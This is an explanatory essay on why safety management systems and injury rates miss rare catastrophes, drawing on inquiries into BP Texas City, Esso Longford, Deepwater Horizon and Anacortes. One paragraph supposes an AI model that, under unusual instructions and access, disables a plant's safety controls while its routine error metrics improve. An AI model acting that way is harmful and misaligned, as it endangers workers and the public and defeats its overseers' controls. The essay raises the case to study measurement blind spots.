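# Why management systems miss rare catastrophes: process safety inquiries and AI management systems

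## What are process safety and management systems?

Process safety means preventing releases of dangerous material or energy that can cause fires, explosions and many deaths. It matters most in refineries, gas plants, chemical works and drilling, where large quantities of flammable or toxic material are kept under heat and pressure. Companies in these industries use a management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, measurements, audits and reviews by which an organisation controls a particular kind of risk. Inquiries into several disasters found that companies had been losing control of their major hazards even while their injury rates were excellent and still improving. Organisations that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) are now adopting management systems of the same general design, so it matters what these systems can detect and what they tend to miss.

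### Two kinds of accident

Much of the vocabulary comes from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The oil company BP set up the panel after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005.

Personal safety, in the Panel's terms, deals with accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. The hazard is close to the worker, who has at least nominal control over it, and the protections are few and fairly simple, such as training, machine guards and gloves.

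Process safety deals with leaks, over-pressure, excessive temperatures, corrosion and metal fatigue. If these are not controlled, they can cause a major accident, a rare but catastrophic event that may affect people living outside the site. Protection depends on many controls, and the people at risk may have no part in most of them.

*Management of Change*, an August 2001 bulletin from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes a process accident at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. One unit there turned tar-like oil into lighter products and left coke, a coal-like solid, in drums several storeys high. In November 1998 a storm cut the power while one drum was about 7 percent full. Oil hardened in the inlet pipe, so the operators could not inject steam by the normal route, and they let the drum stand. When they came to empty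 it, the bottom flange felt cool and sensors on the outside surface read about 230°F, against 800°F for a typical full drum. They concluded that the drum was safe to open once they had put in some steam, but only the material next to the walls had cooled. Hot petroleum vapour came out of the bottom of the drum and burst into flames, killing six people. The supervisor had kept the number of people low, and the workers removing the bolts wore breathing apparatus against toxic fumes, but these precautions did not protect them from the fire.

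In the Baker Panel's view, an effective system for personal safety (preventing injuries such as broken wrists) does not ensure an effective one for process safety (preventing fires like this one). The two systems are different, although the Panel thought that deficiencies in the systems a site uses to prevent accidents were the root cause of most accidents of both kinds.

### What the injury rate counts

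The usual yardstick of workplace safety is the injury rate. The formula appears in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management*:

injury rate = (number of injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. Suppose a refinery has 1,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and three suffer a recordable injury that year. Together they work 2,000,000 hours, so the rate is (3 × 200,000) ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.3.

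That is a very good figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 2.3 for US private industry as a whole and 0.3 for finance and insurance. Real refineries come close to the invented one, and by this measure alone they are about as dangerous as insurance offices. The *Workplace Safety Report* from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, draws on the Bureau's data and gives a rate of 0.4 for refinery workers in 2024, compared with 2.7 for manufacturing.

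The injury rate is a useful measure of how often people get hurt. But it is calculated only from cases and hours worked, not from physical conditions such as the pressure in a vessel or the thickness of a pipe wall. Suppose an explosion at the invented refinery injures 40 employees on the last working day of the year. The year's rate would jump from about 0.3 to 4.3. Before that day, the rate would have been the same whether the explosion was hours away or physically impossible. Any deaths would not raise the Bureau's version of the rate, which covers only nonfatal cases; a separate census counts deaths.

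An injury rate is a lagging indicator, meaning that it measures harm or failure that has already occurred. Process safety also has lagging indicators, such as the number of times that oil or gas unexpectedly escaped from a refinery's equipment or that a safety-critical alarm failed. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are in place and working before harm occurs. The Baker Panel gives the example of the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, but cautions that equipment can still fail when every inspection is up to date. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has advised organisations to use a "basket" of measures. In guidance quoted in Brightmine's *Measuring up*, HSE says there is "no single reliable measure of health and safety performance".

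In 2007 the Panel observed that the United States had well-recognised lagging indicators for personal safety but none for process safety. A manager who wanted a single accepted number to compare their site with others had to use the injury rate.

### Barriers and the ways to look after them

A barrier is a safeguard, technical or human, that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the damage. The Baker Panel distinguishes "hard" controls, such as alarms and better equipment design, from "soft" ones, such as operating procedures, training, supervision and the experience of operators. If pressure climbs in a refinery vessel, an alarm should sound, an operator should know what it means, and a relief valve should open if the operator does nothing. Because there are several barriers, one can fail without an accident. This also makes their decay hard to see, since a relief valve that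 has rusted shut causes no trouble until it is needed.

A near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not, can reveal a weakness without serious harm. The Anacortes refinery had one two years before the fire. In 1996 another interruption left a coke drum partly full. The operators injected water, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. The main consequence was a large cleanup. A company team investigated and recommended written procedures for cooling and emptying partly filled drums. Nobody completed them, so in 1998 the supervisor and operators had no procedure to follow.

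In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires an employer to investigate every incident that resulted in a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. The investigation must start within 48 hours, and the employer must then resolve the findings and document what it did.

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause serious harm, done before any harm happens. The rule requires a team that includes engineers, people who know how to operate a plant and at least one employee with experience of the particular process. The team may use any of several recognised methods, from simple "what-if" questions to fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The team must consider what would happen if the controls failed, and the employer must have the analysis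 updated at least every five years. At Anacortes the useful question would have been "What if the outside of the drum is cool but the inside is still hot?" Heat transfer calculations would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool, but the crew opened the drum about 37 hours after the power failed.

Management of change is a safety review required before people alter something that the plant's safety depends on. The reviewers examine the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety, the procedures it affects, how long it will last and who must authorise it. A refinery would need this review to install a new type of pump, but not to replace a pump with an identical one. The federal rule lists changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not to staffing or budgets. A thorough review would cover those too, because a cut in either can weaken a barrier.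 The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also wanted companies to apply the review to abnormal situations. Emptying the cold-looking drum by an improvised method was a change of this kind, and no engineer attended the meeting where the method was chosen.

The Anacortes case involved two separate failures. In 1998 the crew could not see the danger because the instruments measured the wrong part of the drum. In 1996 people had seen a related danger and written down a remedy, but the organisation did not carry it out. Better measurement would have helped in 1998 but would have done little about the failure to act in 1996.

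### One turn of the cycle

A management system is supposed to catch both. Most modern ones are based on continual improvement, a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking results and correcting, called Plan-Do-Check-Act. HSE bases its general advice to employers on this cycle, which its *Managing for health and safety* (2013) explains to leaders, owners and line managers.

Hand injuries show it at its best. Imagine that the refinery with 1,000 workers has 24 of them in a year.

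- **Plan.** The safety staff read the injury reports and find that half of the cases happened while workers were loosening bolts with a hammer and wrench. They set a target of 12 injuries for the next year and choose a tool that keeps hands out of the way.
- **Do.** The maintenance department buys the tool and trains its crews.
- **Check.** A year later the count is 11. If the new tool had made no difference, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about one time in fifty.
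- **Act.** Managers make the tool standard and extend it to contractors. The remaining 11 reports point to a different problem, perhaps sharp edges on metal sheeting, and the next turn begins there.

Planning and checking work in this example because the injuries are frequent. Two hand injuries a month are enough for the planners to find a pattern, and a year is long enough to learn whether the remedy worked. The injuries are also similar, so a lesson from one applies to the next. A mistaken plan leads to some more cut fingers before the check exposes it, but that harm is tolerable.

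National injury rates are consistent with this kind of learning. The American Petroleum Institute reports that the rate fell from 3.0 in 2015 to 2.3 in 2024 across US private industry, and from 0.6 to 0.4 in petroleum refining. Changes in technology, the mix of jobs and what employers report may explain part of the decline. Still, there is little reason to doubt that counting common harms and correcting their causes reduces them.

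### When the count is always zero

If the manager tracks major explosions instead of hand injuries, the check step will probably find zero whether or not the refinery is well maintained. Suppose a refinery in good condition would have one explosion every 500 years on average. If maintenance slips and the barriers weaken, that interval might shrink to 50 years, making the risk ten times higher. The chance of ten years without an explosion would still be about 82 percent, compared with 98 percent for the refinery in good condition. After ten years without an explosion, a manager can hardly tell which condition the refinery is in and has no result to correct.

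The Baker Panel warned that time without a process accident may feed complacency, as controls deteriorate and workers and supervisors come to rely on how they did things before. "People can forget to be afraid," it wrote. Sociologists call part of this normalization of deviance, in which departures from safe practice come to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Even an actual accident corrects the problem less than one might hope. Process accidents are infrequent and often have unrelated causes, so in the Panel's judgment past ones are little help in predicting where the next will come from.

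The check step can look at the barriers instead of the explosions, because overdue inspections, failed alarms and unfinished recommendations occur often enough to count. This relies heavily on the planning step, where somebody must first work out which barriers stand between the plant and a disaster, including disasters the plant has never had. An audit, the systematic and independent comparison of evidence with set criteria, has the same limit. It can establish whether the company does what the criteria require, but if the criteria leave out a hazard, the audit may well miss it too.

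The same problem can arise in AI. A catastrophic failure mode is a way an AI model could behave that would cause very large harm, even if the model almost never behaves that way. For example, a model might handle millions of routine tasks well but, under some unusual combination of instructions and access, disable the safety controls of the industrial plant it helps to run. Its developer could record fewer wrong answers and fewer complaints every quarter while that behaviour remained just as likely. The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023), uses the same cycle as the refinery's safety department. Its clauses run from planning through operation and performance evaluation to improvement. It defines continual improvement as "recurring activity to enhance performance", and performance as a "measurable result".

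## What did the inquiries find at BP's Texas City refinery?

BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, had a safety management system, regular audits and an improving injury rate when part of it exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. It was the third-largest refinery in the United States, and BP had acquired it in 1999 when it merged with the American oil company Amoco. The fullest account of the accident is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which draws on 370 interviews, more than 30,000 documents and the refinery's own computer records.

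### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a 170-foot-tall distillation tower that separated flammable hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier parts. Crews had shut it down in February for a month of maintenance and were restarting it. The tower normally held about six and a half feet of liquid, according to a video that investigators played at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP American Refinery Explosion Public Meeting* (2007). The level transmitter, which sent the liquid level to the control room, covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. It could not show how far above that span the liquid had risen.

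The night shift began pumping liquid into the tower at about 2:15 a.m. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, but nobody noticed that a backup alarm set a few inches higher did not sound. The operator stopped when the transmitter read 99 percent, which should have meant a level just under nine feet. The true level was about 13 feet. The written procedure called for a reading of 50 percent, but operators usually went well above that. In their experience the level dropped during a startup, and if liquid stopped flowing from the bottom of the tower, the furnace could shut down or be damaged.

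The operator who took over the control board that morning had a one-line logbook entry and no record of which steps the night crew had completed. Instructions about full storage tanks became garbled, and he took them to mean that he should not send the heavier product to storage, so he closed the valve through which it left the tower. From 9:51 a.m., liquid flowed into the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day, and almost none came out. The only supervisor on the shift who knew the unit well left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and no one replaced him.

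The Board later calculated how full the tower had been:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the transmitter was calibrated incorrectly. Investigators explained at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board meeting that it was set for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but the true figure at operating temperature was 0.55. The error probably came from a data sheet last updated in 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. Once liquid completely covered the instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth, and the density dropped as the furnace warmed the tower. The operator also expected to see the level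 fall gently.

He had few ways to catch the error. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had for years been too dirty to use. Flow into the unit and flow out of it appeared on separate screens. The operators were probably also tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew thought overheating was the cause, so they vented some gas, reduced the heat and finally began draining liquid. But the liquid leaving the tower was very hot, and it warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The contents of the tower swelled and began to boil. At 1:14 liquid spilled into the pipe that ran from the top of the tower down the outside, and the weight of that liquid forced open three relief valves 148 feet below.

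The valves worked as designed and protected the tower, but they discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, whose tall vent stack was open to the air. The system was a 1950s design, and neither Amoco nor BP had connected it to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The drum was too small for the amount of liquid, and its high-level alarm failed. About 7,600 gallons, nearly a full road tanker, shot out of the top of the stack in under two minutes, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded at 1:20, most likely ignited by a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum.

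All 15 of the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. They were working on maintenance of other equipment, and none of them was needed for the startup. BP's procedure for clearing such people from the area was a safety review that senior managers had to sign before a startup, but nobody carried it out.

The operators could not see how full the tower was, although staff had reported before the startup that its transmitter and sight glass needed repair. Supervisors postponed the transmitter repair until after the startup because they judged that the maintenance schedule left too little time. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms, again for lack of time, and then initialled the startup procedure as if the tests were complete.

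### The injury rate, the deaths and the bonuses

Before the explosion, the refinery's injury rate was one-third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" rate to the visiting chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". He added that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most of any BP refinery.

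The refinery also had three major incidents that year, in which three people died. In March a furnace pipe ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally, when they opened a pipe they believed they had isolated. The Board classed the fire and the September deaths as failures of process safety. In the 30 years before the 2005 explosion, 23 people had died at the site.

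A site can have a low injury rate despite deaths because of how the rate is calculated. BP's rate included deaths, unlike the government's, but counted each death as one case, the same as a recordable injury. The refinery had about 1,800 BP employees. If they all worked full time, three deaths would add less than 0.2 to the rate, and three fewer recordable injuries, such as sprained ankles, would offset that increase.

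However, the refinery's yearly count of "loss of containment" incidents, in which material escaped from equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not use it to manage the site. Much of the safety effort went into observing how people worked. Under one programme, staff reported 48,000 safety observations in 2004, but few were likely to concern process safety, which the programme did not normally examine.

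The bonus plan had the same bias. Cost categories made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety made up 10 percent. For 2003–2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure. BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths. In his message of 17 March, the head of the refinery said the supervisors' safety efforts had persuaded a senior executive to raise the bonus scores and "improve all of our payouts!"

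Before 2003 the bonus formula also included completion of process safety tasks, such as follow-up work from investigations. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager observed that the rate had fallen since the measure was removed from the formula. Budget pressure may also have contributed to the decline.

According to the Board's report, BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rates had improved. By then, audits and internal studies had warned them about the refinery's condition. The improved injury rates therefore gave executives a reason not to act on a danger that others had already reported to them.

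### Fifteen startups out of nineteen

The tower had often been too full during earlier startups. Investigators examined computer records of 19 startups from the previous five years and reported at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board meeting that the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of them. In nearly half of the startups, it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. BP had a programme to flag departures from safe operating limits, but it was not fully working and did not capture high levels in this tower.

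Operators departed from the procedure for a sensible reason, to keep liquid flowing to the furnace. Nothing terrible followed, and the departure became the usual method. This is a fairly clear case of normalization of deviance. The Board judged the deviations on 23 March more serious than the earlier ones but similar in kind.

These overfilled startups happened about three times a year, often enough to count and correct. The refinery could have applied its improvement cycle to them as it would to hand injuries. It already had the data, but nobody had made the tower's level something to check.

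There had also been warning signs from the blowdown system, which was involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Six produced clouds of flammable vapour at ground level, and in the other two the vapour caught fire. One of those fires, in July 2000, burned for five 12-hour shifts, and no one investigated it.

Three of the eight incidents appeared in none of BP's databases. Staff had reported the other five as environmental releases, and the refinery investigated only two as safety incidents, according to the Board's final report. Investigators gave that number as three at the public meeting. An environmental report mainly covers how much material escaped, while safety investigators would also ask what might have happened if the cloud had ignited.

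### What the hazard analysis left out

Teams at the refinery carried out a hazard analysis of this unit in 1993 and revised it in 1998 and 2003. They used a hazard and operability study, in which specialists from several disciplines go through a process and use guide words, such as "more" or "no", to ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or level departed from its intended value.

Considering the deviation "more level" in the tower should have led the teams to the accident scenario. The 1993 team listed the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. But in all three analyses, the teams failed to trace how liquid from an overfilled tower would pass through the relief valves, fill the drum and come out of the stack. They also did not assess whether the drum could hold such a release.

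A separate safety review of the relief system concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, citing the level transmitter and its alarm. But the refinery never put these instruments on its list of critical equipment, and their maintenance suffered. The Board found no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the explosion. The reasoning was circular. People dismissed overfilling because the instruments would prevent it, then gave the instruments no special care because they had not recognised overfilling as a serious possibility.

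The teams also overlooked earlier incidents in the unit. In February 1994 another tower had overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the operators, and vapour had escaped through the blowdown stack. The 2005 accident happened in much the same way, except that the vapour ignited. The federal process safety rule requires a hazard analysis to address earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, but the 1998 revision of the unit's analysis did not mention the 1994 incident, and the 2003 revision left out a vapour release from January 1999.

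### Two inquiries with different tasks

In August 2005, after two more serious accidents at Texas City, the Board issued an urgent recommendation that BP convene an independent panel. BP agreed and formed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, which conducted the second inquiry. The panel's eleven members included a union safety specialist, a former director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and a professor of system safety engineering.

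The Panel's task was to review BP's safety culture, safety management systems and corporate oversight at all five of its US refineries, but not to determine the root causes of the explosion. That was the job of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which also examined BP's management in London and the federal regulator because the disaster was so serious. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, told a Board meeting that the two reports had "very different methods and objectives".

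The Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had relied too much on injury rates and that this had impaired its perception of process safety risks. It found significant process safety problems at all five refineries, so it is hard to explain Texas City as one badly run site. The Board also concluded, in March 2007, that the very low injury rate at Texas City had given BP a misleading indicator of process safety. In its view, injury rates were useful for tracking frequent, minor accidents but were little help in judging the control of major hazards. Three of BP's process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had already published an article in 2004 saying that days away from work were a poor guide to process safety.

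The agreement between the Board and the Panel is useful evidence, though somewhat weaker than agreement between two unrelated studies, because the Board had called for the Panel and cited its findings in its own report. Both also examined a single company after a disaster. Their evidence shows that people at BP took false comfort from a low injury rate, but not that refineries with low rates are more likely to explode.

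The Board looked beyond the injury rate and listed budget cuts and weak oversight by BP's directors and senior executives among the root causes. A better indicator might have made the danger harder to ignore, but BP would still have had to pay for the repairs.

### The regulator used the same yardstick

An outside inspector might have noticed what BP's executives missed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law, was mainly responsible for such inspections. The Board found that OSHA's national focus on workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rare, catastrophic accidents. Under that approach, a refinery with one-third of the average injury rate would be a low priority for inspection.

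OSHA had recognised this problem 15 years earlier. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA reported to the President that the petrochemical industry had a lower accident frequency than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and that it would include the risk of catastrophe when setting its priorities. In 1992 it chose comprehensive process safety inspections, which could take weeks or months, as its main way to enforce the new federal rule.

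From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors made only nine planned inspections of this kind in the industries OSHA had singled out as most dangerous, and none was at an oil refinery. State agencies made 48, six of them at refineries. During the 1990s OSHA also began to collect injury data from individual workplaces, which improved the targeting of ordinary inspections but probably gave injury rates still more influence over which sites were inspected. OSHA was also short of expertise. An official in one of its Houston offices told the Board that the agency's only fully trained and experienced process safety team worked there and had three or four inspectors. In Britain, a team of specialists spent between 80 and 150 days a year inspecting each of the country's nine refineries.

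OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. It made no planned inspection in 2004, the year of the three deaths. Over the 20 years before the explosion, it proposed $270,255 in penalties against the site and collected $77,860. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 wilful violations, meaning that the company had intentionally disregarded the law or been plainly indifferent to it. BP paid a fine of $21 million, then the largest in the agency's history. So many violations almost certainly built up over time, and a thorough inspection before March 2005 would probably have found many of them, but OSHA, like BP's executives, was focusing on injury rates. The Board recommended that OSHA use indicators of process safety to choose sites for inspection, and called on the industry and its main union to develop a national standard for such indicators.

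## Did the same pattern appear at other sites?

Two other disasters make it harder to believe that BP was simply an unusual company. One happened in 1998 at an Australian gas plant run by Esso, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon. The other, in 2010, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. But the rig belonged to the contractor Transocean, which kept its own safety figures and ran its own safety programmes.

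### The cold heat exchanger at Longford

Esso's plant at Longford was the only supplier of natural gas to the state of Victoria. The oldest of its three units, Gas Plant 1, dated from 1969. It used a light oil, called lean oil, to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from chilled gas. Heating the oil then drove off the hydrocarbons. The hot oil warmed other vessels on its way back, including a heat exchanger labelled GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C.

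The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which relies largely on the findings of a Royal Commission, describes what happened. During the night before 25 September, so much cold liquid condensed from the gas that its level in one tower rose beyond the range of the instruments, as also happened later at Texas City. Some of the liquid probably spilled into the oil stream. By about 8:30 a.m. the pumps that circulated the lean oil had stopped, and the operators could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing through GP905 with no hot oil to warm it. Computer modelling later suggested that within about an hour the vessel cooled to −48°C, a temperature at which its steel was brittle.

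A second heat exchanger nearby began to leak. At about 11 a.m. a supervisor decided to shut down the unit, and staff then tried to stop the leak by warming the exchanger with lean oil. When a pump finally started, hot oil also entered GP905. Part of the vessel warmed while the rest stayed cold, and at about 12:25 p.m. the stress cracked a weld and one end broke open. The escaping vapour drifted 170 metres to some gas-fired heaters and ignited.

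Two employees died and eight were injured. The fire spread to pipes connected to the other two units, so all three stopped, and Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the outage affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

The workers could see ice on the equipment, but most did not know what it meant. The Royal Commission blamed poor training and the lack of any current procedure for handling a loss of lean oil. An old manual, no longer in use at the plant, told operators to shut down the absorbing towers if the oil stopped, but did not explain the danger. Engineers might have recognised it, but Esso had moved them to Melbourne in 1992 without assessing the risks. The judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offences said only one man had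 known the danger. He was a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the Navy, and he left the area just before the vessel broke.

### Nearly five years without a lost-time injury

The year before the explosion, Smith (1997) reported in an Australian petroleum journal that Esso's employees had worked almost 13 million hours, over nearly five years, without a lost-time injury. Even at a rate of 0.3 injuries per 200,000 hours, they would have had about 20. The record covered 18 offshore platforms and the onshore plants. Smith credited several safety initiatives, including methods for workers to look for hazards in their own tasks, and described an attitude that no injury was acceptable, even one that needed only first aid.

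These efforts probably protected people. But the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* that the focus on lost-time injuries also contributed to the disaster. In his account, Esso judged whether a repair was urgent for safety by asking whether the fault could cause a slip, trip or fall. A faulty valve that helped control the cold liquid therefore went unrepaired for two weeks, and operators had to work around it by hand. Staff also used the incident reporting system mainly for events that had injured someone or could have. About a month before the explosion, the warm oil stopped flowing and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. Esso didn't investigate because nobody reported it.

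The Royal Commission disagreed with the first part of this argument, finding that Esso's maintenance priorities had not contributed to the explosion. Hopkins thinks the Commissioners concentrated on causes that create legal liability, such as inadequate training. The part about reporting is better supported, because the Commission also thought that a report of the earlier incident would very likely have revealed the danger.

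Esso had another chance to find the hazard. It had done hazard and operability studies, the method used at Texas City, on its other two gas units. It planned one for Gas Plant 1 in 1995 and budgeted for it every year until 1998, but never carried it out. An Exxon audit missed the omission. Hopkins says Esso put off the study to save money, but the Commission heard no satisfactory reason for not doing it.

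The Commission found it inconceivable that such a study would have missed the factors behind the accident. Exxon's internal investigation concluded only that a study "might have identified" the hazard, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). There is some reason for caution, because three hazard analyses at Texas City failed to trace where an overflow would go. Still, a loss of oil flow is one of the first things a study team would consider, and the old manual contained part of the answer.

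### The celebration on the Deepwater Horizon

Drilling crews fill a well with a dense fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas below. An unwanted inflow of oil or gas is called a kick, and an uncontrolled release is called a blowout. If a kick grows, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a device on the sea floor that seals the well.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes how this protection failed on 20 April 2010, about 50 miles off Louisiana. The crew was temporarily plugging the well so that BP could produce oil from it later. The cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but BP and Transocean staff misread a pressure test and concluded that it had. They then began replacing the mud with seawater, which is lighter. Oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed. By the time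 the crew closed the blowout preventer, some of the oil and gas had already passed it, and it exploded when it reached the rig. Eleven people died and 17 were seriously injured. The rig sank, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped.

Senior BP and Transocean officials were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time incident, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012). They had drilling experience, but their tour concentrated on personal safety. The federal offshore regulator had given BP nine safety awards between 1989 and 2009 and Transocean six between 1999 and 2008, based mainly on personal safety criteria. BP was a finalist for another award when the well blew out.

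In 2004 Transocean carried out what it called a major accident hazard risk assessment, which produced 27 recommendations. Of these, 23 concerned warning signs, protective equipment, storage lockers and disposal containers, one called for more training, and three called for equipment such as public address systems and smoke detectors. Smoke detectors can help people escape from a fire, but they don't keep gas in a well. The Chemical Safety Board judged that none of the recommendations addressed the risk of a major accident.

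Transocean had identified blowouts as a hazard. It rated them as severe but of low or negligible likelihood, and relied mostly on procedures, training and manually operated controls. The low rating may have been reasonable for a single rig, but the company did not go on to recommend strengthening those defences.

Its daily safety work had a similar emphasis. Everyone on the rig had to fill in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Crew members told reviewers that meetings dealt with the number of cards instead of their content, and some hesitated to write honest ones because they feared colleagues would be punished. In September 2009 Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's leading indicators were "just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

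The bonus scheme shows how little the blowout affected these measures. The Chemical Safety Board reports that Transocean's injury rate was 0.74 for 2010, lower than the 0.85 recorded by October 2009, even though 11 people had died on one of its rigs. The formula for executives' safety bonuses produced a payout of 115 percent. Because of the deaths, a committee of directors set the injury-rate part to zero, which still left 67.4 percent. Transocean called 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, its chief executive apologised, and the safety bonuses went to the families of the dead.

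### Two warnings about slow detection

Four months before the blowout, another Transocean crew came close to the same disaster. On 23 December 2009, the Sedco 711 was working for Shell in the North Sea. A barrier in the well passed a test, then failed while the crew was replacing heavy fluid with lighter fluid. The crew was sending the returning fluid to reserve tanks, which made it harder to notice that more was coming out than going in. A technician monitoring the fluid reported an increase, but the driller attributed it to another cause. When the flow kept rising, the technician did not report it again.

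Gas and mud reached the rig, but nothing ignited, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. The incident caused 11 days of lost time and cost about €5.2 million. Shell's investigators concluded that people on the rig and onshore had believed a barrier could not fail once it had passed its test, so the crew looked for other explanations of the warning signs.

This was close to what the Macondo crew needed to know. At the end of March 2010, Transocean's well operations manager for the Gulf of Mexico was "still on the fence" about whether to issue an advisory. The company prepared one, dated 5 April, which warned crews against becoming complacent after a barrier passed a test. But it described the event only as a "well control event" and left out most of what had gone wrong, which a separate North Sea advisory described more fully. The manager who should have sent it to the Gulf rigs was on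 holiday, and neither he nor the person covering for him forwarded it. Transocean also posted it on an internal document system that would have alerted only employees who had subscribed, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received it.

A better email might not have been enough, because neither advisory dealt with why the crew had trusted the barrier or why no one had acted on the technician's warning. The Chemical Safety Board also cites a similar event on a Transocean rig off West Africa in February 2009, when the crew did not detect a kick until gas had passed the blowout preventer.

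The second warning came from the Macondo well itself. On 8 March 2010, at a depth of about 13,250 feet, oil and gas flowed into the well (a "kick") for roughly 30 minutes before the crew noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, which covers the Board's 2012 findings, gives 33 minutes. The crew regained control after an inflow of 35 barrels. By Transocean's own figures, crews had caught 84 percent of kicks in 2009 before the inflow reached 20 barrels.

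BP's rules required staff to record the kick in its incident reporting system, but nobody did, and the BP manager in charge of the rig's wells said he had not known about the requirement. BP's specialists studied the rock and the pressure in it to reduce lost drilling time. One of their lessons was that rig staff should communicate better with the Houston office, but they did not ask why the crew had taken so long to react. On its own form, Transocean attributed the kick to drilling into abnormal pressure and listed no corrective actions.

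Ten days after the March kick, Transocean's rig manager emailed his BP counterpart that the crew needed to get better at recognising hazards. After the blowout, the BP manager called the crew's response to the kick "very poor". But neither company had investigated it as a safety failure, and six weeks after the kick the crew again failed to notice an inflow, this time for almost twice as long.

Like the overfilled startups at Texas City, kicks were common enough to count and learn from. Transocean recorded 71 across its rigs in 2009. BP's 2009 summary of safety measures for the Gulf of Mexico did not include kicks. It had spaces for overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk, but nobody had entered any figures.

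### Three years after the Baker report

BP had received the Baker Panel's report a little over three years before the blowout. It had responded with a new management system that covered process safety, and had committed to using the system in drilling as well as refining. By April 2010 it had only partly introduced the system in the Gulf. A senior manager told the Board's investigators that "we were just getting started".

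The gaps were basic. BP's assessment of major accident risk in the Gulf covered the facilities it owned but not the rigs it hired, such as the Deepwater Horizon. A document meant to connect BP's safety system with Transocean's covered only six issues, all about personal safety. The offshore staff the Chemical Safety Board interviewed were generally unfamiliar with process safety management.

One likely reason is that the Panel had examined refineries, and its lessons had to reach a different part of the company. Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor who served on another inquiry into the blowout, told the Los Angeles Times that BP's exploration and production staff "had their own deep-seated culture". BP said the inquiries had led it to make substantial changes.

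BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, still judged safety by injuries and deaths after the blowout. In July 2010, according to the Chemical Safety Board, he told employees that BP's safety record had been improving, with both on a downward trend, and called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend".

### The Board's other cases

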